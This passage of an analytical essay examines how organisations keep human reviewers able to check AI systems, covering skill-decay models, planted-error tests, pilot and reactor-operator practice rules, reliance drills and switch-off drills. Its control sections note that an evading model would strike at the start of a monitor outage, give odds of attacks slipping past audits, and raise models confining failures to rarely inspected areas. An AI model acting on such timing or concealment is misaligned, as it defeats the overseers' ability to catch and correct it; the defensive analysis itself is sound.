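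Gan and Gan calculate how much a skill floor of 50% adds to an organisation's costs. It adds nothing for the organisations with the weakest and middle checkers, because they already hold enough skill. For the organisation with the best checker, it adds 0.106 per period, in the model's arbitrary units, to an optimised cost of 0.701, an increase of about 15%. The total is still a third lower than the 1.203 for the organisation with the middle checker. In this simulation, then, the organisation does better to use the better checker and spend part of the saving on a reserve than to refuse the checker for the sake of people's skills.

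Catching half the errors is a modest standard, though. A floor of 99% would take a trained skill of 15.5, more than six times what the middle organisation has. Accepting more false alarms during an outage reduces the training needed to meet any floor. If the organisation with the best checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the share of errors it catches at the start of an outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training. Reviewers would then hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, which a company could probably tolerate for a few days.

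A floor also does not require anyone to estimate how often outages will happen, which an organisation can rarely learn from its own short history. Average uptime is a poor guide to the value of skill. Gan and Gan compare two checkers that are each down 20% of the time, one with outages that occur independently each period and the other with long outages. With independent outages, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the organisation whether the checker is up or down. With long outages, it is worth only 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation then has the least reason to build skill while the checker works, which is when building it would be most useful.

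The case for a floor is stronger for control infrastructure, because an AI system might choose when to misbehave. The simulated organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% at the start of an outage that follows a long period of normal operation. A model trying to evade its overseers would wait for that moment. The AI control protocols that Greenblatt and colleagues proposed in 2024 have people audit a limited number of suspicious outputs, and assume that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan point out that such a protocol can become less safe if the auditors get worse, even when the monitor and the audit budget stay the same.

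Even a floor gives limited protection against a deliberate attacker. If auditors catch 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. The auditors would very likely catch others, but that warning may come after the damage is done. An attacker can also choose a kind of error that nobody tested for, or produce more output than people can read.

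### Measuring the reserve with planted errors

To use the reserve rule, an organisation has to measure its own values. Gan and Gan recommend planting faults (seeded errors) in cases that testers have otherwise verified. The reviewers should not have seen the cases before, and should have only the information they would have in a real outage. Testers also have to include clean cases to calculate a false-alarm rate.

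With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half the faults with a 5% false-alarm rate. The standard error of d′² is about 0.8, which is small enough to distinguish her score of 2.71 from the 8.56 she would need to catch 90% of faults at the same false-alarm rate. Adding clean cases helps because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. Using 400 clean cases cuts the standard error of d′ to 0.16.

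Measuring how fast skill fades is much harder. In the simulation, a reviewer with the middle organisation's skill would lose 0.37 over one period without practice, less than half the standard error of a single test. Detecting a change that small in one person would take more than 3,000 faulty and 3,000 clean cases in each test. An organisation therefore has to wait longer between tests or combine the results of many reviewers. It can then estimate the survival rate by relating each score to the previous score and to how much the person practised in between. It can get the lead time from training records, which show how long earlier trainees took to become competent.

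The same cases can show whether people defer to the checker. If the staff score 2.71 alone and the checker scores 6.25 alone, together they should score 8.96, the sum of the two. If they score only 7, either the staff and the checker are using much of the same evidence, or the staff are ignoring some of what they know when the checker's answer differs from theirs. If the checker's own score falls on fresh cases, it has started to fail silently.

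Tests with planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error the testers thought to plant. Researchers who evaluate control protocols already write attacks for AI monitors to catch, and these can serve as planted errors. The researchers could give the flagged outputs to the human auditors and score the auditors too. People may look harder when they know they are being tested, so it would be better to mix the planted cases into ordinary work, provided that someone removes them before they do any harm.

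### When AI failures become too rare to learn from

Planted errors might also help to maintain skill. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm decides how much of the work to route through a person instead of leaving it to the AI. They call this share engagement, h, and it includes careful review as well as hands-on work. People learn from engagement at a rate φ, but only to the extent that the AI fails, which it does with probability π. They lose skill at a rate γ through the work they leave to the AI. Skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss:

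φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, π shrinks and the required engagement rises towards 100%. Bauer applied the formula to several professions. The required engagement is 75% for software, where the failure rate is 30%, and 92% for radiology, where it is 10%. If AI failures in software fell to 3% and nothing else changed, the required engagement would rise to 97%.

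These percentages were calculated from a formula with rough inputs, not observed. Bauer took the software failure rate mainly from studies of security flaws in AI-suggested code published in 2022 and 2023, when coding models were far weaker than they are now. He based the rate at which radiologists lose skill partly on the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. The formula covers only people less capable than the AI. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill, however little they practise.

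The assumption that people learn only when the AI fails is the weakest part. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then sees the correct answer learns from it whether or not an AI would have been right. The Turkish students in the control group learned mathematics without AI. The assumption fits people who mostly approve AI output and start thinking only when something goes wrong, but not people who practice deliberately.

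Bauer tests what happens if checking a correct output also teaches something. If it teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the requirement for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. If it teaches just as much, the requirement is 53% and no longer depends on how reliable the AI is. He believes it actually teaches close to nothing, because wrong AI suggestions badly misled inexperienced readers in the mammogram experiment. But that experiment measured how people judged images with the AI's answer in front of them, not what they learned.

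Other evidence suggests a higher value, at least for some ways of working. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators, which hardly ever fail, improved students' skills. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that programmers and students who delegated whole tasks lost understanding, while some other ways of using AI preserved learning. But Caosun and Aral (2026) note in *The Augmentation Trap* that in Shen and Tamkin's coding experiment, people who stayed mentally engaged while using AI learned more than those who delegated but less than those without AI.

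So the formula gives a good reason not to rely on real failures for practice, but it does not justify making people do 92% of the work. If planted faults teach as well as real ones, a software team could use them to raise the failure rate its reviewers see from 3% back to 30%, which would lower the required engagement from 97% to 75%. Unaided exercises with quick feedback may work even better, because people can learn from every case.

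### When people choose how much to delegate

Other models track how skill and reliance on AI change together. Caosun and Aral use the simplest rule, in which skill grows through work without AI and fades through work with it. In the long run, skill settles at a person's full potential multiplied by the share of work done without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half her work ends up at half her potential. This rule is an assumption of the model. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses the same equation, so its results do not test the rule either.

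*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Delegating costs them practice, which makes the AI look even better by comparison. If the share of delegated work is fixed, everyone ends up at the same skill level wherever they started. If the share adapts, people either become fully skilled and stop delegating, or delegate everything and lose the skill. Small differences at the start can decide which happens. Beginners are most at risk because even modest delegation can lead to them losing the skill, and a better AI leads more people to lose it. When the model let people learn from the AI's output, a bad outcome was still possible, though skill then settled above zero.

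The main result is a mathematical proof, but it concerns an equation that was chosen for its qualitative behaviour and not fitted to data. The extremes are unrealistic, because few experts stop using a good tool altogether. The feedback loop is believable, however, and it gives an organisation a reason to set in advance a practice floor, a required minimum of recent unaided practice. If each team could adjust the floor according to how well the AI was doing, people would practise less as the AI improved.

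*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar loop and adds social pressure to delegate. In its simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 as long as the AI's capability is below 0.80. Average skill drops to 0.59 when the AI's capability reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. The paper puts the critical threshold at about 0.85. By its conversion of benchmark scores, GPT-4 had reached that level in 2023.

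The threshold is a product of the simulation, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. In their basic equations, the skilled state remains stable until the AI's capability reaches 1. The collapse at 0.85 appears when they add random variation between people. They set how fast skill fades by fitting one number to one result from each of four fields, which cannot show whether the curve has the right shape. Their readings of the studies are also doubtful. They count the Turkish students' lower exam scores as lost skill, although those students had learned less in the first place, and they treat 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% fall in ability.

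Their warning that lost skill is practically irreversible does not follow from their numbers either. They estimate that people who start from zero skill and stop using AI would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half their capability. Solving their equation with the same settings gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. That may still be a long time, but it is much shorter than the centuries they suggest for a society that has delegated to AI for a decade.

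In Park and colleagues' simulations of compulsory practice, with AI capability at 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raises average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as 92% more capability than without the policy, but elsewhere they say it preserves the majority of human capability, which is wrong because average skill is still below one half. Skill passes one half only when people do 40% of tasks unaided.

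The other two models give lower values for the same 20%. Caosun and Aral's rule gives 0.20 of full potential. Huang and Vishnoi's equation gives 0.11, with the share fixed and the decay rate they use in their plots. The three scales are not strictly comparable, but estimates from 0.11 to 0.31 vary too widely to support choosing a percentage. All three may also be too low for some skills. Park and colleagues put manual flying at only 5 to 15 minutes per flight, yet the 747 pilots in the simulator had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand.

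An organisation would do better to decide what share of errors its reviewers need to catch, then adjust the amount of practice based on test scores. It could start with one day in five without AI because that is manageable, test its reviewers on planted errors after six months, and add practice if they score below the level the reserve rule requires. If they score well above it, the organisation can cut back.

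## Practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators

Airlines and nuclear power stations in the United States have had minimum practice requirements for decades. Aviation's binding rules require much less hand-flying than the industry's reputation for keeping professionals in manual practice suggests. Most of what regulators have written on the subject is advice.

### What airline pilots have to do

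The main binding rule, set out in US regulations (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*), is that nobody may serve as a required pilot on an airliner without having made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more take-offs and landings, observed by a check pilot. One of these take-offs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

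The rule doesn't mention the autopilot or require any set amount of hand-flying. The equivalent rule for commuter and charter captains, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, is more explicit and counts only take-offs and landings the captain made as the only person handling the controls.

A short-haul pilot can meet the airline requirement in a day or two of normal work. It matters mostly for relief pilots on long flights, who take over while colleagues rest and may seldom land the aircraft. FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landing practice as a routine chore for them, and many domestic pilots also needed it during the pandemic.

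Another rule does require hand-flying, but only in training. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, introduced it in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (Federal Register, 2013), after recommendations from accident investigators and an act of Congress. *Pilots* (eCFR), the current text, requires every airline pilot to practise the following in a high-grade simulator every 24 months: flying slowly by hand, flying a departure and an arrival on instruments, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a full stall and from extreme pitch or bank angles. Pilots must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. An airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask to train pilots some other way for up to a year.

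The airspeed exercise prepares pilots for false readings like those that troubled the 747 pilots. It teaches them to ignore the faulty instrument and fly by the angle of the nose and the engine power.

The intervals in these two rules seem reversed. The 90-day rule covers take-offs and landings, the part of the job that pilots still do by hand most often. The airspeed exercise trains diagnosis, a skill that fades faster, but it is required only every two years. Pilots may well get more practice in the other simulator sessions and checks they have in between, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

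### What regulators only recommend

*Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory circular with no legal force, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. This includes whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The circular also suggests varying which systems pilots switch off. Turning off the flight director as well as the autopilot makes pilots work out the steering themselves, so they practice thinking as well as handling.

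The captain should decide when to hand-fly, after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue, the crew's experience and the state of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket policies, such as never hand-flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

Nobody has shown how many hours of practice keep a pilot proficient, so it is reasonable to object to any particular minimum. The FAA nevertheless requires three landings in 90 days, though it is hard to see what evidence would favour three over four. A somewhat arbitrary minimum can still be useful if it is easy to meet and check. A quota of ten hours would be harder to defend, because it could push pilots into hand-flying on a bad night to make up their total.

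European regulators are more cautious than the FAA. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, when feasible, on normal flights. EASA notes that the FAA contemplates extensive manual flight in normal operations, but asks for a careful assessment of the conditions before pilots practise on commercial flights. It decided that the safety concern did not justify a binding directive, so its recommendations are not mandatory.

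The disagreement is partly about who bears the risk. A pilot who hand-flies a busy arrival may be better prepared for a failure next year, but today's passengers bear any extra risk of an error. EASA points out that automation makes routine flying more precise and leaves the crew more attention for monitoring. Neither regulator estimates how much risk manual flying practice adds or removes.

In 2019, the United States and three other countries asked ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, to study pilots' dependence on automation. Their working paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, reported that manual-flying errors caused or contributed to 92% of flight-path accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2016. That figure shows that the errors are dangerous, but not how many of them more practice would have prevented. It also leaves out the accidents that automation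 prevented, and fatal accident rates have fallen as cockpits have become more automated.

The four countries also noted that ICAO's standards lacked many of the manoeuvres that the FAA requires, so the American rules are not a worldwide minimum. An ICAO working group has since found many pilots too reliant on automated systems and deficient in basic hand-flying, according to Massy-Beresford and Broderick in *ICAO Study*. The air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA (2026) reports that automation dependency was still on the agenda of ICAO's flight operations panel in 2025.

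### How much hand-flying pilots do

In 2016 the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew manually. AviTrader's *Report reveals FAA currently failing to ensure manual flying skills* adds that the agency was not ensuring that airline training focused enough on manual skills. An inspector can check a pilot's landings against the 90-day rule, but a log of landings doesn't show when the autopilot was off.

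Airlines can measure how much their pilots fly by hand, because their aircraft record it. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, the regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flight at three large airlines averaged less than five minutes per flight. At that rate, a pilot who did only the three take-offs and landings required every three months would fly by hand for less than 15 minutes in that period. Three airlines are a small sample, but the FAA also finds that pilots usually fly manually only during take-off and landing.

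RASG-PA also reports that 5,650 pilots responded to a survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association. They broadly agreed that manual skills remain essential and fade without regular practice, and IATA concluded that a significant number had seen their own handling deteriorate. The pilots were judging themselves, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

Among surveyed pilots in Latin America and the Caribbean, 62% said their airline did not allow and support manual flying without limitations, while 70% said it did so within specific limits. The limiting conditions included bad weather, gusts, heavy traffic and fatigue. The most common description of their recent manual flying, given by 28%, was take-off and landing only. Restricting manual flying to easy conditions is sensible on any given flight, but it gives pilots little practice in the conditions where hand-flying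 is hardest.

Sunjoo Advani, head of the consultancy International Development of Technology, and Kathy Abbott of the FAA presented a newer survey, of airlines, at a training conference in 2025. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the airlines admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. The article gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23, so 30% is about seven. About 17% trained manual flying only in simulators, and opinion was divided on whether any practice on normal flights should be mandatory.

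Every European airline in the survey said it knew how proficient its pilots were and trained them both in simulators and on normal flights. These answers are hard to take as typical of Europe, because EASA says some operators there require full automation at all times except take-off and landing. The respondents were also the chief pilots and training managers responsible for the results. Advani himself questioned some replies that said the safety department monitored pilots' skill, because he would have expected the training department to do it.

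Advani had more direct evidence from one airline outside Europe, whose flight data showed that 25% to 30% of pilots applied significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The landings were not necessarily bad, so a test of the outcome alone could have missed the poor technique. He also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off and the flight controls in a degraded mode. Data from one airline and an anecdote do not establish a crisis, but they suggest that seniority is not a reliable sign of manual flying skill and that testing is a better measure. Advani planned a fully anonymous survey for 2026, which might bring franker answers.

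### Why pilots leave the automation on

Company policy is the simplest obstacle to practice. AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills* reported that most airlines mandated automation for almost all phases of flight. Respondents to Advani's survey similarly commented that many airlines discouraged or prohibited practice on passenger flights. A captain cannot use the discretion the FAA recommends if the airline forbids it.

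Even where the manual allows hand-flying, pilots may avoid it because of flight data monitoring, in which software checks each flight's recordings for departures from set limits. A pilot who is out of practice will probably stray further from the ideal path than the autopilot would, and the software may flag the flight. According to one survey comment, pilots "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". According to another, less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones.

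RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate more variation in the flight data of crews who are practising, and reassure pilots that they will not be punished for hand-flying. EASA wants airlines to use the same data to check whether manual flying is making deviations larger or more frequent. An airline could do both by looking for trends across all its pilots and letting individual crews declare a practice flight beforehand. It would still have to investigate dangerous flying, so it could not promise pilots complete immunity.

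Simulators avoid most of these problems and let pilots practise manoeuvres that would be too dangerous with passengers on board, such as a full stall. But Advani considers them too forgiving to be enough on their own, because they lack real weather, changing traffic, fatigue and genuine surprise. Pilots also get to know the exercises, and the FAA cautions that well-known manoeuvres, such as a hand-flown approach on one engine, may not measure underlying skill. It suggests unexpected tasks, such as hand-flying a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

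### Shifts and tests for reactor operators

Reactor operators have less discretion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator for a particular plant, and the licence conditions in eCFR's *Licenses* include a minimum amount of recent work. To stay active, an operator of a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours, or roughly a ninth of a full-time job. Under the eCFR definition, the operator must fill a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, so a licensed manager cannot count time in an office. Operators of research and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter.

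An operator who misses the minimum must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague before resuming the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

A lapsed pilot can return after three supervised take-offs and landings, which may take one simulator session. The difference between the requirements for pilots and reactor operators makes some sense. Puentes reported in a 2011 thesis, quoted by RASG-PA, that flying skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency within five minutes of practice. A returning reactor operator also has to learn what has changed at the plant. The operators Bainbridge described came in before each shift for that reason, and the tour and handovers serve the same purpose.

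Shifts alone are weak evidence of skill, because an operator can spend all seven shifts watching a reactor run steadily at full power. The NRC therefore also requires an annual operating test, in which operators perform a sample of the actions their job might demand. They must also take a written examination as part of a training programme that repeats at least every two years.

The regulations list 27 operations and faults for operators to practise where they apply to the plant. Operators practise 12 of these every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including the failure of a nuclear instrument and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the reaction. They can use a simulator for any they do not carry out at the plant. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise without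 touching the controls, which fits their job but does less to maintain their own handling skill. The NRC may also let a plant replace the list with a programme based on a systematic analysis of what its operators do.

The simulator requirements and operating tests date from a 1987 rule (Federal Register, 1994). Plants normally write and administer the tests themselves, so they have an incentive to make them easy. The NRC can run the examination instead, and it inspects the programme every two years. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should spend about a week on site, and at least two examiners or inspectors should be there while the plant gives its annual test. The plant must keep each operator's answers and results until the operator's licence comes up for renewal, and the NRC will not renew the licence of an operator who has not passed.

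An inspector can see how much an operator has worked and how well the operator did in the test. That makes the reactor rules easier to enforce than advice to pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. Easier enforcement doesn't prove that reactor operators are better prepared than pilots, and serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether they are.

### Looser rules for new reactors

In 2026 the NRC began moving away from fixed numerical requirements for operator practice. A rule that took effect on 29 April, which the NRC describes as an alternative framework for licensing future commercial plants, lets reactor owners set their own minimums. It divides plants by whether they depend on their operators to bring an accident under control. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* calls those that do "interaction-dependent" and those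 that don't "self-reliant".

eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* covers the plants that depend on operators, and eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* covers the self-reliant ones.

| | Existing power reactors | New plants that depend on operators | New self-reliant plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Plant designs a programme and the NRC approves it | Plant designs a programme |
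| Return after a lapse | 40 supervised hours | Steps set out in the plant's programme | Steps set out in the plant's programme |
| Repeat testing | Operating test every year, plus a written examination | Full examination at least every 24 months | Plant proposes the interval and the NRC approves the examination programme |

The new rules are stricter about operators who fail or do not complete the repeat examination. These operators must stop work until they have finished any necessary retraining and passed. Under the older rules, the NRC "may" require more training before an operator returns.

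There is a good argument for the flexibility, because seven shifts a quarter may be pointless at a plant where operators have almost nothing to do. A plant-specific programme could replace idle watching with useful exercises. But owners could also use the flexibility to save money by cutting practice. At plants that rely on operators, how far owners can cut will depend largely on what the NRC accepts as enough practice. The check is weaker at self-reliant plants, because the rule does not require the NRC to approve their proficiency programmes separately. Bainbridge's concern applies particularly to these plants, since their operators will hardly ever need to act. If the design does keep the plant safe without them, though, a loss of skill should also do less harm.

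The rules for existing plants could change too. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced a revision of the older operator rules, and a later NRC schedule listed the proposal for June. The shift minimum and the annual test were still in force in early August. The NRC has also adjusted how examiners grade mistakes in operating tests, so that grades better reflect how much each mistake affects safety.

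The NRC's revised oversight of large reactors also devotes about 38% fewer resources to safety inspections, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The figure covers all safety inspections, so inspections of operator training may be cut by more or less than that. But a regulator needs more evidence about how training programmes work when plants have more freedom to set their own.

### Choosing a rule for the monitor's reviewers

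A company that wants its staff to stay able to audit the silent monitor could borrow from both industries by requiring a few hours of unaided log-reading each month and testing reviewers on faults they have not seen. Both are needed because reviewers could fill the hours by skimming logs without thinking, and a test alone would encourage them to cram and then let the skill lapse. If a reviewer's hours and test result point to different conclusions, the company should rely on the test result. A reviewer who fails should stop approving changes until he or she passes, as at the new reactors.

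Reviewers can do most of their practice on a copy of the monitor. The copy can process real logs, so it need not be as artificial as a flight simulator, and a missed fault does no damage. The copy has to stay up to date, just as the new reactor rules require a simulator's models to match the plant's most recent load of fuel. A monitor's code may change every week, and reviewers who practise on last quarter's version may not recognise a fault in the current one.

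The company should set a minimum amount of practice and let the team choose when to do it. Airlines and captains have been free to decide how much pilots fly by hand, and the typical amount seems to be a few minutes per flight. A team in the middle of a security incident should be able to postpone its practice, but not to cancel it every month for more urgent work. The company would also have to leave practice hours out of its productivity figures. Otherwise, reviewers who look slow when they work without AI will have a reason to avoid practice, just like pilots who fear that hand-flying will get them flagged in the flight data.

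## Drills, audits and red teams without AI

Practice hours and individual tests can show that each reviewer is able to find a fault in the AI monitor, but not how the team would perform together. To test that, the company can slip mistakes into the monitor's output on an ordinary working day, while people are relying on it, and see whether the team notices. It can also switch the monitor off for two days to see whether the team can keep watch over the agents without it.

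### Slipping mistakes into the AI's advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in which an investigator secretly makes a real AI tool perform worse and watches whether its users still follow its advice. Users who reject the bad advice pass. The test resembles a phishing simulation, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

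Hunter and colleagues' main example is doctors who use an AI model to draft replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but medically important mistake. If a doctor tried to send it, the system would block the email and show the doctor what was wrong. Investigators don't have to write each mistake themselves, because a model can often produce them on request. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user convincingly, it said a heart sound came from a narrowed valve instead of a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without that instruction, it usually gave the right answer.

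A reliance drill has five steps: choosing a mistake to plant, assessing the risk, running the drill, looking for any harm it caused, and correcting over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better themselves. The planted mistake therefore has to be bad enough that the person would have done better alone. How bad that is depends on the job, since a quick answer with a small error may still beat a slow correct one when speed matters.

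Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic, but they could hurt somebody. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend the drills when the risk is too high. They rule out live drills for nuclear command and control and would use a separate training environment instead. After a drill, investigators should talk to the people they tested, who may start rejecting good advice, become anxious about being tricked, or turn to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. Somebody who misses a mistake would get a warning first, then a training course if it kept happening.

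Scoring is harder than in a phishing test because a doctor who approves a wrong diagnosis may not have known the right one, whereas anybody can decline to click on a link. The organisation therefore also needs the same doctor's unaided score on similar cases, and a count of how often the doctor rejects sound advice. With one planted mistake per thousand emails, the results are more useful for judging a department than a single doctor. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would meet about 12 planted mistakes in a year, and catching nine of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 43% to 95%.

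Hunter and colleagues also designed, but did not run, a randomised trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted mistakes and feedback on them. It would test whether a drill makes students less over-reliant on AI, and whether it also makes them distrust good advice. Reliance drills are a sensible way to measure over-reliance, but their ability to reduce it will remain unproven until someone runs such a trial.

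In a drill for the silent monitor, the organisers could make the monitor skip one type of log entry and time how long the staff take to notice. They would have to keep an unaltered second copy running, with its alerts going only to them, so that a real attack during the drill did not get through.

### How approving agents' work wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also proposes planted mistakes as one remedy for the problem that "oversight degrades the overseer". Somebody who works with an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's steps, judging whether those steps are safe and keeping track of a long plan. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers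 take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, which would make the next reviewer less careful. A model that could predict what people seldom inspect might also confine its failures to those areas. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed system.

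Mitchell and colleagues recommend using many remedies together. Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the agent's. Managers can look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. If a reviewer misses a planted error, managers can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff can regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval, and nobody should have output targets that reward approving quickly. Breaks, rotations and planted errors still work after a reviewer's judgement has slipped. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it, and that users may dislike systems that make them less reliant.

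The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of the research it cites has little to do with oversight, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. The colonoscopy studies supported a temporary dip more than lasting damage. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but people may still get better at it. The remedies are worth trying even if no skill has been permanently lost, because a reviewer who has stopped reading already lets faults through.

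### Running a switch-off drill

In a switch-off drill, an organisation turns the AI off and sees whether people can keep the service running. Hospitals have the most relevant experience, because their electronic record systems sometimes fail while patients still need treatment. These systems are mostly not AI, but they took over work that staff used to do on paper.

*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) examined a ransomware attack that hit a 300-bed hospital on the US East Coast in 2016. Every computer system was down for about 48 hours, and staff spent another 48 hours bringing systems back one by one. The hospital had disaster plans and met the relevant regulations, which require a plan but don't specify how to test it. Its laboratory had practised for some computer failures, but its emergency department had never held a comprehensive drill.

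A drill needs a sign that people should stop using the system and someone with the authority to act on it. At King's College Hospital in London, an intensive care unit lost its records system for eight hours. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report that the unit's plan allowed it to switch to paper and keep working. But the network had failed only in patches, and the hospital had no general plan, so staff took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault. If a drill opens with an announcement that the system is down, staff don't have to work out what has failed. The company could instead let its monitor miss a test command and measure how long the engineer on shift takes to declare the monitor untrustworthy.

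The next step is the handover. Nurses in the ransomware attack had no formal downtime training and relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic records. Those colleagues were soon overloaded because they also had their own patients. Bainbridge predicted this kind of reliance on the last generation to learn the manual job. Some drills should therefore exclude these veterans to show what the team will be able to do after they retire. The people taking over also need current instructions, but the hospital had left outdated downtime procedures in place beside the new ones.

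The organisation also has to decide what minimum service it will maintain before the drill starts. During the attack, laboratory staff had to do by hand what machines normally did, but doctors and nurses kept ordering the full range of tests, and the laboratory fell behind. The company with the monitor would face the same problem within minutes. If a reviewer can read 300 commands an hour and each agent issues 60, ten reviewers can watch 50 agents. If thousands are running, the team must already know which 50 to keep running and how to suspend the rest.

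A short drill at a quiet time can mislead. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that took its system down from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, after warning every department. Doctors issued 22 prescriptions through a backup program, and each took less than 19 minutes on average to carry out. This was a good test of the backup program, but weak evidence of whether the staff could have coped without any computers on a busy day. A company can begin with an hour, but it should occasionally run a drill past the end of a shift, when people get tired, unfinished work piles up and a second team has to take over.

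Scoring a drill takes preparation. The ransomware study reports that laboratory results took 62% longer during the downtime, which matches the average for the 11 types of test that slowed down. Including the four types that got faster, for which there were very few records, lowers the average to about 39%. Both figures leave out the time it took to get results to the doctor, because staff rarely wrote it down. People interviewed for the study described delays of several hours. At a second hospital, none of the paper records were complete enough to analyse. Anyone running a drill should therefore appoint observers who only record. In the monitor drill, they would time how long the team took to declare the failure and to reduce the agents to a number it could watch, and would count the dangerous commands it missed.

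The last step is to give each problem a person to fix it and a date for trying again. When the AI returns, it should only advise at first, while people keep doing the job and compare their decisions with its suggestions. Many hospitals have evidently not reached this step. Becker's Hospital Review summarises a study of 76 safety reports linked to record-system downtime, 46% of which indicated that staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. Those reports cover only outages where something went wrong, so the share for all outages may be lower.

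None of these studies compared hospitals that hold drills with hospitals that don't. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found that workload rose substantially during a breakdown, while the effect on crowding varied. It suggests that preparation was probably important, but it was an observational study and could not establish that. The better argument for drills is that they expose specific problems, such as doctors not knowing that the laboratory is working by hand, while there is still time to fix them.

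### Restoring power and making aluminium by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes how they also obstructed the recovery. They wiped computers, ruined communications devices at substations and, in one case, flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages.

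The companies restored power to everyone within three to six hours because field staff could still go to the substations, switch the equipment to manual and close the breakers by hand. The companies then had to work without much of their automation, and two months later they were still operating under constraints. SANS praised the staff but warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks manually.

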